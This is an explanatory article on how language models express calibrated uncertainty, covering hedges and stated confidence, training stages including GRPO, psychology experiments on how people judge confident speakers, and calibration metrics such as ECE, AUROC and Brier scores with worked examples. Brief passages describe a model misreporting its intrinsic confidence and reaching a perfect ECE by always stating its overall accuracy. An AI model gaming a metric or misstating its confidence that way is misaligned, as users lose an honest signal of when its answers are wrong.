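# How language models learn to express calibrated uncertainty, and the role of reward design

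## What it means for a language model to express uncertainty

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Many people ask them factual questions, and some of the answers are wrong. A reader who cannot check an answer has to judge it by its wording, which helps only if models sound more certain when they are more likely to be right.

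Suppose a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened. A model might give the correct year flatly, "The Suez Canal opened in 1869," or with a hedge, "I think it was probably 1869." If the user has asked for its confidence as a percentage, it might write, "1869, 70% confident." It might also write, "I don't know."

### Forms of expressed uncertainty

The words "I think" and "probably" are *hedges*, words or phrases that signal doubt. The 70% is a *stated confidence*, a probability that the model writes in its answer (many papers call it verbalized confidence). "I don't know" is an *abstention*, declining to give a specific answer. The flat assertion signals no doubt, and a reader will usually take it as certain.

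A model produces each of these replies using probabilities that the user does not normally see. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The *token probability* of "1869" is the probability that the model assigns to that text at that point. Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. That count is a common estimate of the model's *intrinsic confidence*, or how strongly it favours an answer.

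When a model writes "probably", it conveys a range of confidence rather than an exact number, and the range depends on the audience. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, recruited ten speakers of each of seven languages to read hedged answers and mark the lowest and highest confidence each answer conveyed. In English, the marked range averaged 23 percentage points. Japanese readers rated the strongest expressions lower than readers of the other six languages did.

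The different forms often disagree within a single model, even though the same network produces them all. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave short logic stories to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In a typical story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the text rules out either two boxes, which settles the location, or only one, in which case the model should express doubt. On the 300 stories that left the matter open, the model still expressed certainty 14% of the time when it replied in ordinary words, 27% when its instructions offered "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5, even though any score below 5 counted as doubt. The study tested only this one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and larger models may do better. But the stories were the same in all three formats,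 so the differences must come from how the researchers asked the model to express doubt.

In everyday use, people rarely ask a model for a confidence score, so they have to judge its uncertainty mostly from its hedges. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions without mentioning uncertainty. The models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging was a real but weak sign of error. (The study counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges but not "likely", so a looser definition would count more wrong answers as hedged.) The researchers also asked each question with its key detail removed, for example "Of which tribe was this chief?" in place of a question that named Geronimo. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on about a third of these prompts.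 On the rest, they answered as if they had the detail, and their wrong answers contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to the complete questions.

The forms are related, however. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared models' choices to abstain with a token-based measure of confidence, taken before abstaining was an option. Models abstained more when either this measure or their stated confidence was lower. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well, but it added information that the token-based measure lacked. The forms therefore seem to partly reflect overlapping information, rather than all reproducing a single internal number.

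### Calibration, accuracy and honesty

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct at that confidence. Take ten questions on which a model states 70%. If seven of the ten answers are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only four are right, it is *overconfident*: it states higher confidence than its rate of correct answers supports. (A real test needs far more than ten questions, and it covers every level of confidence that the model uses.)

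Calibration differs from accuracy. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses at random between two options and reports 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers. Conversely, a model that answers 95% of questions correctly but reports 100% confidence in every answer is accurate but slightly overconfident.

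Calibration also differs from honesty about an inner state. A model might answer 1869 in only five of ten runs, yet state 90% confidence. If its answers at 90% are right nine times in ten, the figure is calibrated, but it misreports the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how strongly it leans towards the answer. Another model might give the wrong answer, 1859, in every run and state 100%, which matches its intrinsic confidence. Researchers call agreement between expressed and intrinsic confidence *faithful calibration*, and it does not depend on whether the answer is true. The distinction matters for training because a reward that compares answers with the facts can favour calibrated statements without measuring the model's intrinsic confidence.

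Uncertainty can come from missing knowledge or from chance, and more information can reduce only the first kind. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training data would support a better forecast than 50%. Uncertainty about the Suez Canal comes from missing knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a given answer to a question with a known solution is already either right or wrong, so only a predictor with limited information or computing power has reason to be unsure of it.

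Published comparisons conflict on which form of confidence is best calibrated. Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude in 2023 and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, which they estimated from repeated samples. Using stated confidence often cut the calibration error in half. In 2026, Terranova and colleagues found nearly the reverse in 23 open models answering multiple-choice questions. Token probability was best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated samples, hedges, and stated percentages. When some of the models wrote free answers without options to choose from, hedges were better calibrated than token probability. The results also vary by language. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reported an average gap between confidence and accuracy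 of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability, while the two gaps were about equal in English.

Some of this conflict comes from the measurement. The probability of a token depends on all the text before it, so an answer has no single token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average was 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a confidence. This change alone reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Both measures depend on how they are taken, so it would be a mistake to treat token probability as the model's true opinion and stated confidence as a distorted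 report of it.

### How a model learns what to say

Developers train a model in stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual ones.

Training begins with *next-word prediction* (strictly, next-token prediction) on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The developers show the model a passage, it assigns probabilities to the next token, and they adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in its training text.

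*Fine-tuning on examples* teaches the model to reply to questions. Developers collect questions with good answers and continue the same next-token training on them. The model also picks up the style of the examples.

In *preference training*, people, or models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers usually use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores the quality of an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. When they do this with reinforcement learning, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

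The last of the usual training stages is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A program scores the model's output by comparing its final answer with a known solution, as in mathematics, or by running the code it wrote. The score doesn't depend on human preferences. Damani and colleagues write the reward as 1 if the answer matches the solution and 0 otherwise, which makes it a *correctness-only reward*.

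Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained in this order, with about a million examples for fine-tuning, a million pairs of answers for preference training, and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Other developers order the stages differently. DeepSeek's R1 went through large-scale training on checkable problems before its main round of general fine-tuning, and finished with a mixture of checkable rewards and preference scores. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and then training one final model to imitate them all; Kimi K3 had nine such teachers. Because a finished chatbot has been through several kinds of training, readers can't tell from the way it expresses doubt which training signal produced that behavior. Researchers have to change one signal and hold the rest fixed to find out.

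### Rewards, policy updates and GRPO

A *reward* is a number that scores a piece of text the model has produced. Its only effect is on the next adjustment of the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model is a *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do, which here means what to write. In each training cycle, the model writes a response, something scores it, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring text more likely.

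In its simplest form, that change is

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, θ the model's parameters, and πθ(y | x) the probability that the model gives to the response. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability fastest. The step size α keeps the change small. The formula subtracts a baseline b, typically an average of recent rewards, from the reward r. If the response scored above the baseline, the parameters move along the gradient and the response becomes more likely, and if it scored below, they move the opposite way. Most systems also cap the size of each update, and many subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point.

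*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is a widely used way to set the baseline. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm that commonly relied on an additional model to predict rewards. GRPO does without that model. It draws several responses to the same question, scores each one, and measures each score against the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

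The result, Aᵢ, is the *advantage* of response i, and it replaces (r − b) in the update. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero (*OR Else*, 2026).

Suppose GRPO draws four replies to the Suez question and scores them with a correctness-only reward. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
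| "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." | 1 | +1 |
| "I think it was probably 1869." | 1 | +1 |
| "The Suez Canal opened in 1859." | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | −1 |

The standard method computes one advantage for the whole response and applies it to every token. The update therefore reinforces the "I think" and "probably" in one correct reply along with the year, and it reinforces the flat wording of the other correct reply just as much. It discourages the confident error and the abstention equally. If all four replies had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

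This procedure does not take confidence into account unless the reward designer includes it. The same is true of the other training stages, which favour the words people happened to write, the examples developers chose, or the answer a judge preferred. But at every stage the model also produces text on questions it is likely to get wrong, and the training signal makes some ways of handling those questions more likely than others. What does each training signal reward a model for saying when it is unsure?

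## How people learn to signal uncertainty

People learn to signal uncertainty partly from others, who teach them what a feeling of doubt means and may trust them less after a confident mistake. Psychologists have tested both ways of learning, and their experiments show when other people reward calibrated speech and when they simply reward sounding sure.

### Recognising and reporting doubt

People have to notice that they are unsure before they can say so. Psychologists call this monitoring of one's own thinking *metacognition*. In the opinion article *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) argue that people learn conscious metacognition mainly from one another. They accept that infants may inherit a core capacity for automatic metacognition, which works without deliberate attention, but they think other people teach us three further skills they call discrimination,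 interpretation and broadcasting.

*Discrimination* means telling a feeling of low confidence apart from other feelings, such as fear. People do this imperfectly. Briefly flashing a disgusted face at participants slightly changed their confidence in an unrelated visual judgement. Beta blockers, which may dampen bodily arousal, made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Heyes and colleagues suggest that adults teach the distinction, for instance when a coach tells a nervous athlete that she is "keyed up" rather than unprepared. The suggestion is plausible, but these two experiments show only that people mix the feelings up, not that they are taught to tell them apart.

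*Interpretation* means working out what a feeling indicates. The evidence is better here, because experimenters have changed people's interpretations in the laboratory. People usually take a statement that is easy to process as more likely to be true. But participants who saw a series of statements in which the false ones were easy to process and the true ones were hard began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Teachers give a similar lesson when they warn children taking hard multiple-choice tests that a question with an obvious answer may be a trap. Heyes and colleagues count the laboratory results as learning from others, since the experimenter arranged the lesson. But a person might learn the same thing alone, from surroundings that happened to pair ease with falsehood.

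*Broadcasting* means turning the feeling into words or gestures that others understand. Two speakers need to agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", and on roughly how likely a "sure" claim is to be right. Members of one culture generally agree on the order of such expressions but not on the exact probabilities, which fits the wide ranges of probability that readers assigned to hedges in Terranova and colleagues' study. In laboratory studies, groups making joint decisions about ambiguous images quickly developed a common way of expressing confidence, and the groups that coordinated better were more accurate. Few people would doubt that we learn these conventions from others, and they complicate comparisons between groups. For example, finance professionals report more confidence than the general population, but they may simply have learned to talk that way.

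Training can improve people's ability to judge how certain they are, as well as their vocabulary for expressing it. In one trial that Heyes and colleagues describe, experimenters randomly assigned people to mindfulness training or nutrition advice. Afterwards, the mindfulness group's confidence was a better guide to which of their memories were correct.

Heyes and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that good ways of monitoring one's thinking spread over generations because more people copied them. They acknowledge that this has less support, partly because nobody has seriously investigated it. Twin studies have found a genetic component in how confident people tend to be overall, but as of 2020 none had examined how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The experiments do support the claim that people can learn from others what a feeling of confidence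 indicates and how to express it.

### When children begin to judge speakers by calibration

Listeners tend to believe whoever sounds surest, a habit that psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. Even two-year-olds prefer to imitate people who look confident. If listeners judged speakers only by their confidence, speakers would have little reason to admit doubt. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) reports three experiments with 662 children aged 3 to 12 that tested when children start to ask whether a speaker's confidence has any basis.

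In the first experiment, 502 children watched videos of two women naming the animal pictured inside each of four covered boxes. One woman always sounded certain ("It's a rabbit for sure!") and the other always hesitated. For about half of the children, both women had looked inside the boxes, so the confident one had good reason to be sure. For the rest, neither woman had looked, and the researcher revealed that both had answered wrongly. Both women then saw some unfamiliar animals and confidently gave them different names. The children said which name they believed and which woman they would ask about other animals.

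Three- and four-year-olds chose the previously confident woman about equally often whether she had looked in the boxes (53% of trials) or not (51%). Five- and six-year-olds chose her 57% of the time if she had looked and 48% if she had not. When asked which woman was smarter, children began to count unjustified confidence against her at just under five.

Those results leave open whether children were avoiding the bluffer or giving the hesitant woman credit for her caution. The other two experiments separated these explanations. In one, 84 children aged 4 to 8 saw two confident women, only one of whom had looked in the boxes. On 58% of later trials, the children preferred to learn from the woman who had looked (chance was 50%), and 73% of them called her smarter. In the other, 76 children aged 5 to 8 saw two hesitant women. One had looked in the boxes, so only the other had good reason to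 hesitate. The children showed no reliable preference for either woman, and even the seven- and eight-year-olds gave no credit for justified doubt.

Children therefore seem to penalise bluffing years before they reward honest uncertainty. Birch and colleagues urge caution about the third experiment, because failing to find a preference is weak evidence that none exists. A child might also excuse a woman who hesitates over a picture she can see, because the picture could be unclear.

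A study by Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, which Birch and colleagues discuss, found something similar for outright admissions of ignorance. When asked how many leaves are on all the trees in the world, one speaker gave an exact 15-digit number and another said nobody could know precisely. Only children older than about nine picked the second speaker as the better expert. Even these older children may have been rejecting the absurd number rather than approving of "I don't know".

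Adults do not always keep track of calibration either. In another experiment described by Birch and colleagues, two witnesses disagreed about who had hit a ball through a window. Both also got the ball's colour wrong, but one had said "I know" and the other "I think maybe". Once adults learned of the error, they sided with the witness who had hedged, while five- and six-year-olds stayed with the one who had sounded sure throughout. Adults who did the task under an extra mental load responded like the children, so holding a confident mistake against someone takes attention and memory.

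### Confidence as commitment

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that a confident speaker puts her reputation at risk. If her claim proves false, she loses more trust than she would have lost by hedging. A speaker who expects this has a reason to sound sure only when she has good grounds, so listeners have a reason to believe her, even though anyone can sound confident.

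They tested the idea in four experiments. In the first three, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more. But participants might have lost trust in any adviser whose bad advice they had followed, confident or not. To test this, the researchers also had some participants in the third and fourth experiments choose between advisers who differed in competence. These participants followed the more competent adviser, and when that advice failed, their trust fell less than it did among participants who had followed an adviser because of the adviser's confidence.

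Research on witnesses had already suggested the same. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students. In one, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, so participants were using it to judge how reliable each witness's confidence was in general.

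However, a confident speaker can be wrong for good reasons. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) again used opposing witnesses to a car accident and concluded that credibility depends on whether people were justified in believing what they said. In one of their two experiments, with 105 participants, a confident witness lost credibility after an error but regained it when the error turned out to be understandable.

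*Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) repeated that experiment online and added the reverse case, in which the witnesses were right by luck. Participants read statements from two witnesses, one confident and one not, who identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. Participants then rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which statement to believe. They did this at the start, again after learning whether the identification was correct, and again after learning how good the witnesses' evidence had been.

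In the first experiment (108 people), both witnesses were wrong, but the man they named had an identical twin who was friends with the driver. In the second (109 people), both were right, but camera footage showed that the passenger had his back turned, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| What participants knew | Confident witness, credibility | Unconfident witness, credibility | Share believing the confident witness |
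|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1:* statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| Both had strong evidence | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| *Experiment 2:* statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Both had weak evidence | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The confident witness's rating fell by about 1.7 points when he was shown to be wrong and recovered most of that when participants learned about the twin. His final rating was still slightly but significantly below his first, a lasting drop that the 2008 experiment had not found. When he was right by luck, his rating fell below the unconfident witness's as soon as participants learned how little he had seen. Participants thus judged him on whether his confidence suited his evidence, as well as on whether he was right.

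The unconfident witness's rating stayed between 3.79 and 4.10 throughout both experiments. Expressing doubt made him less persuasive at the start, but it protected him when he was wrong and did not hurt him when he was right. A speaker who is unsure therefore loses little by hedging. A speaker with good evidence does better to sound confident, since the highest rating in either experiment went to the confident witness who had just been proved right.

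These were short written stories about an invented court case. Within about seven minutes, participants learned how sure each witness was, whether he was right, and what he had been able to see. In ordinary life, listeners seldom learn all of this about anyone.

### When overconfidence pays

Some overconfident people lose their standing when others learn how badly they performed, and some keep it. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the difference to whether people put their confidence into words. In one experiment, 444 people online chose a partner for a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs, with a chance of a $50 prize that depended on both partners' scores. Some participants read the candidates' own assessments. One candidate wrote that he had done better than the vast majority in a practice round, and the other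 that he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched videos in which the candidates talked about where they came from, one sprawling across the chairs and speaking firmly, the other hunched and quiet.

At first, 68% of those who read the assessments and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. After everyone learned that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of the readers chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one. The pattern held when women played the candidates, and when 256 students met the candidates in person or read their statements.

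Tenney and colleagues propose *plausible deniability* as the explanation, because a confident posture does not commit anyone to a particular claim. To test this, they showed other participants videos of two men who gave their names and then tapped answers on a tablet, one briskly and one with hesitation. They told some participants that the men were doing the emotion task and others that the men were rating products. After learning that both men had scored poorly on the emotion task, 47% of the first group chose the confident man, compared with 63% of the second. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so the confident man was protected when participants could not connect his manner with the task he did badly on. An explicit statement such as "I'm 90% sure it was 1869" does not give a speaker this protection.

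Listeners who know little about a question are also the easiest to sway. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026), 203 people estimated how many animals were in a picture, saw another participant's estimate and confidence, and could then revise their answer. On average, they moved 37% of the way towards the other estimate, but 50% when they were unsure and the other person was confident. A second experiment, in which 213 people predicted state results in the 2020 US presidential election, produced the same pattern with smaller shifts. Participants did not learn during the task whether anyone had been right, so expressing high confidence carried no risk.

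If confidence persuades and often goes unpunished, people have a motive to become more confident. In *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, Van der Weele and Schwardmann describe an experiment in which participants took an intelligence test and bet on how well they had done, which gave them a financial reason to report their real beliefs. Those who had heard that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. Van der Weele and Schwardmann conclude that people deceive themselves to convince others. If so, a reward for persuasion can distort what people believe about their own abilities as well as what they tell others.

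### What feedback changes

Speakers can learn from the penalty for a confident error only if they notice it. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested whether people adapt when others punish their overconfidence. He asked 216 people to make ten predictions about whether a stock would end above or below a reference price, and to state their probability of being right. After each prediction, they learned whether it was correct. Some predicted in private, while others acted as advisers to a client. The client was shown each adviser's stated confidence, and the adviser earned a raffle ticket each time the client paid to see a prediction.

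The client was in fact a computer program that Van Zant had modelled on the choices of real advice seekers. It rewarded confidence only in the first round. After that, each percentage point of confidence in a wrong prediction lowered the adviser's odds of being hired next time by 5%, while confidence in a correct prediction did not raise them. An adviser who wanted to be hired again should therefore have expressed less confidence after the first round.

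Across advisers and people predicting in private, average confidence was 81%, but only 53% of predictions were correct. Advisers were modestly more overconfident, and the gap remained in the tenth round. People predicting in private became slightly less confident after a mistake, but advisers did not. Van Zant's later experiments indicate that advisers deliberately stated more confidence than they privately felt when others would assess their competence and looking competent was to their advantage. This conflicts with the self-deception that van der Weele and Schwardmann report. Both findings may be right, because van der Weele and Schwardmann measured people's opinions of their own test performance, while Van Zant measured their certainty about particular judgements.

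It was also hard for advisers to see that overconfidence was losing them work. Clients hired an adviser in only about three of the first nine rounds, and chance played a large part in their choices. When Van Zant looked only at advisers whose overconfidence and lost work were strongly correlated (beyond about 0.5), they were no longer clearly more overconfident than people predicting in private. Clearer feedback might have reduced overconfidence, or ten rounds might be too few to undo a lifelong habit.

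Even clear information about accuracy does not reliably fix overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes asked people to judge from five clues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly, but they rarely did. They performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. In two experiments, neither telling participants the right answers nor showing them how their confidence compared with their accuracy reduced their overconfidence. In a third, an enhanced version of the confidence-and-accuracy feedback reduced it, and participants then used the equation more and made better judgements.

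Good feedback on one task can improve people's calibration on others. In a study by Carpenter and colleagues, cited by Heyes and colleagues, feedback on people's confidence in visual judgements also improved their calibration on a memory task. Weather forecasters, the standard example of well-calibrated experts, get unusually good feedback for years. They give a probability for a definite event, such as rain tomorrow, and soon find out whether it happened. Meteorologists can also grade these forecasts with scoring rules that favour honest probabilities.

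Social pressure can lower confidence as well as raise it. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, had people decide which of two circles contained more dots and then rate their confidence. The answer affected only the participant's own payment on some trials and the payment of everyone in their group on others. People were equally accurate but less confident when others depended on them. The larger sum at stake doesn't explain this, because quadrupling the payment for people playing alone didn't change their confidence.

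Bao and colleagues then gave a separate sample of 108 people feedback after every trial, with regular summaries showing that they did about equally well on both kinds of trial. The feedback raised confidence overall and brought it into line with accuracy on trials that affected only the participant. But participants remained less confident when others depended on them, and this difference did not shrink as they received more feedback.

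### Five conditions for learning calibrated speech

Together, these researchers' experiments suggest five conditions needed for social life to teach people calibrated speech. The list is a synthesis that none of the researchers offers, and no experiment has tested all five conditions at once. The list is also useful for examining how a language model learns, since a reward in training serves some of the same functions as a listener's trust does for people.

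1. **Someone learns whether the claim was true.** Until then, the confident speaker usually has the advantage.
2. **They remember how sure the speaker sounded.** They also have to connect that confidence with the claim that failed, which is easier with explicit words than with a firm voice or an expansive posture.
3. **A confident error costs more than a hedged one.** Listeners in the witness experiments imposed this extra cost, though they relaxed it when the speaker had good evidence.
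4. **Admitting ignorance costs less than an error.** The support here is the thinnest, because most of the experiments compared confident answers with hesitant ones and did not offer "I don't know" as an alternative.
5. **The verdict reaches the speaker.** It has to be clear enough to learn from, and it has to outweigh whatever else she gains by sounding sure.

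## How the calibration of expressed confidence is measured

One confident mistake is weak evidence about calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated speaker is wrong one time in ten when she is 90% sure. Researchers therefore ask a model many questions with known answers. For each reply, they record a confidence between 0 and 1 and whether the answer was right, and then they summarise these pairs.

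The summary measures can disagree. For example, two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get five right. Model A states a confidence of 0.9 on five answers, three of which are right, and 0.5 on the other five, two of which are right. Model B states 0.5 on all ten.

### Calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as a condition that must hold at every level of confidence c:

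P(answer is correct | stated confidence = c) = c

A *reliability diagram* shows this condition graphically by plotting stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal. Model A's points, at (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4), both lie below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident. Model B's only point, at (0.5, 0.5), lies on it. As Guo and colleagues warn, the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or thousands.

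The simplest number to compute is the *calibration bias*:

bias = accuracy − mean confidence

Model A's bias is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the minus sign indicates overconfidence. Model B's bias is 0. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, which makes overconfidence positive. A model with zero bias can still be miscalibrated, because overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another.

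*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces this problem by measuring the gap separately at different levels. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Half of Model A's answers are in bins where accuracy and mean confidence differ by 0.3, and half are in bins where they differ by 0.1, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. Model B's ECE is 0.

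### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Model B is perfectly calibrated, like the random guesser that Tian and colleagues described. But if a user has time to check only three of its ten answers, its stated confidence doesn't help them choose which. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always yields an ECE of zero. A model can therefore reach a perfect ECE by learning its overall accuracy and stating that as its confidence in every answer.

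AUROC measures what Model B lacks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

Model A has five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In nine pairs the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. Twelve pairs are ties, and in four the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. All of Model B's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.50, which is chance level.

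AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Model A would still score 0.60 if it had stated 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. AUROC therefore can't detect overconfidence, but it is useful when confidence has no agreed numerical value. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used only AUROC to evaluate models that labelled their confidence "high", "medium" or "low", because those words have no defined probabilities.

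### The Brier score and other proper scoring rules

The *Brier score* takes account of both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

Model A's three right answers at 0.9 score 0.01 each, its two wrong answers at 0.9 score 0.81 each, and its five answers at 0.5 score 0.25 each. The total is 0.03 + 1.62 + 1.25 = 2.90, or 0.29 per answer. Model B scores 0.25 on every answer, which is better because lower scores are better.

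The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*: a speaker gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the speaker states q. With probability p the loss is (q − 1)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². The expected loss is

p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The speaker's choice of q does not affect the second term. The first term is never negative and equals zero only when q = p, so stating any other value increases the expected loss. If the speaker may state only whole percentages, the best choice is the one nearest to p, by the same formula.

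Some sensible-looking scores are not proper, such as the unsquared distance |q − a|. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. If p is 0.7, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.42, but falsely claiming certainty gives only 0.30. Minimising this score therefore means rounding every belief above one half up to 100%.

The *logarithmic score*, also called log loss, is another proper rule:

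L(q, a) = −a · ln q − (1 − a) · ln(1 − q)

The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mostly at the extremes. When a model's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98 to 0.998, and it can never exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty rises from 2.3 to 4.6 to 6.9, and it is infinite at a confidence of exactly 1. The penalties behave the same way when confidence in a right answer falls toward 0. A single mistake made with extreme confidence can therefore dominate a model's average logarithmic score, which is a reason for caution when evaluators suspect errors in their answer key. The difference also matters when developers use these scores as training rewards.

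Because the Brier score mixes two qualities, it does not measure calibration directly, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out. A standard decomposition separates them. If we group answers by stated confidence,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + acc(1 − acc)

where acc is overall accuracy. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups, so lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy, and it is larger when different confidences go with different rates of success. For Model A the sum is 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29. For Model B it is 0 − 0 + 0.25.

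Model A's ability to sort its answers therefore improves its score by 0.01, while its overconfidence worsens the score by five times as much. But overconfidence is easier to correct than a poor ability to sort answers. Replacing Model A's stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 with the accuracies it actually achieved, 0.6 and 0.4, would make it a better forecaster than Model B, which can't be improved in this way.

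| | Model A | Model B | Model A, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration bias | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Real systems can resemble Model B. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. After recalibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 with ten bins, lower than that of agreement among repeated samples. But it had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). In nine of ten combinations of model and test, the recalibrated confidence stayed close to the overall success rate and never rose above 0.50.

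A Brier score should also be compared with a baseline. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions, on which a random guesser who always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. The paper concludes that Gemini, the most accurate model, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores give little support for that conclusion, because the two models' scores round to the same figure and the measure also reflects accuracy.

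### Turning hedges into numbers

These formulas need numbers, but models mostly express doubt in words. One solution is to convert each expression to the number people take it to mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several psychological studies into a table of values for 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings per expression. "Impossible" is 0, "toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. When an answer contains several hedges, as in "I think it was probably 1869", they average the values, because earlier research found that listeners tend to do the same.

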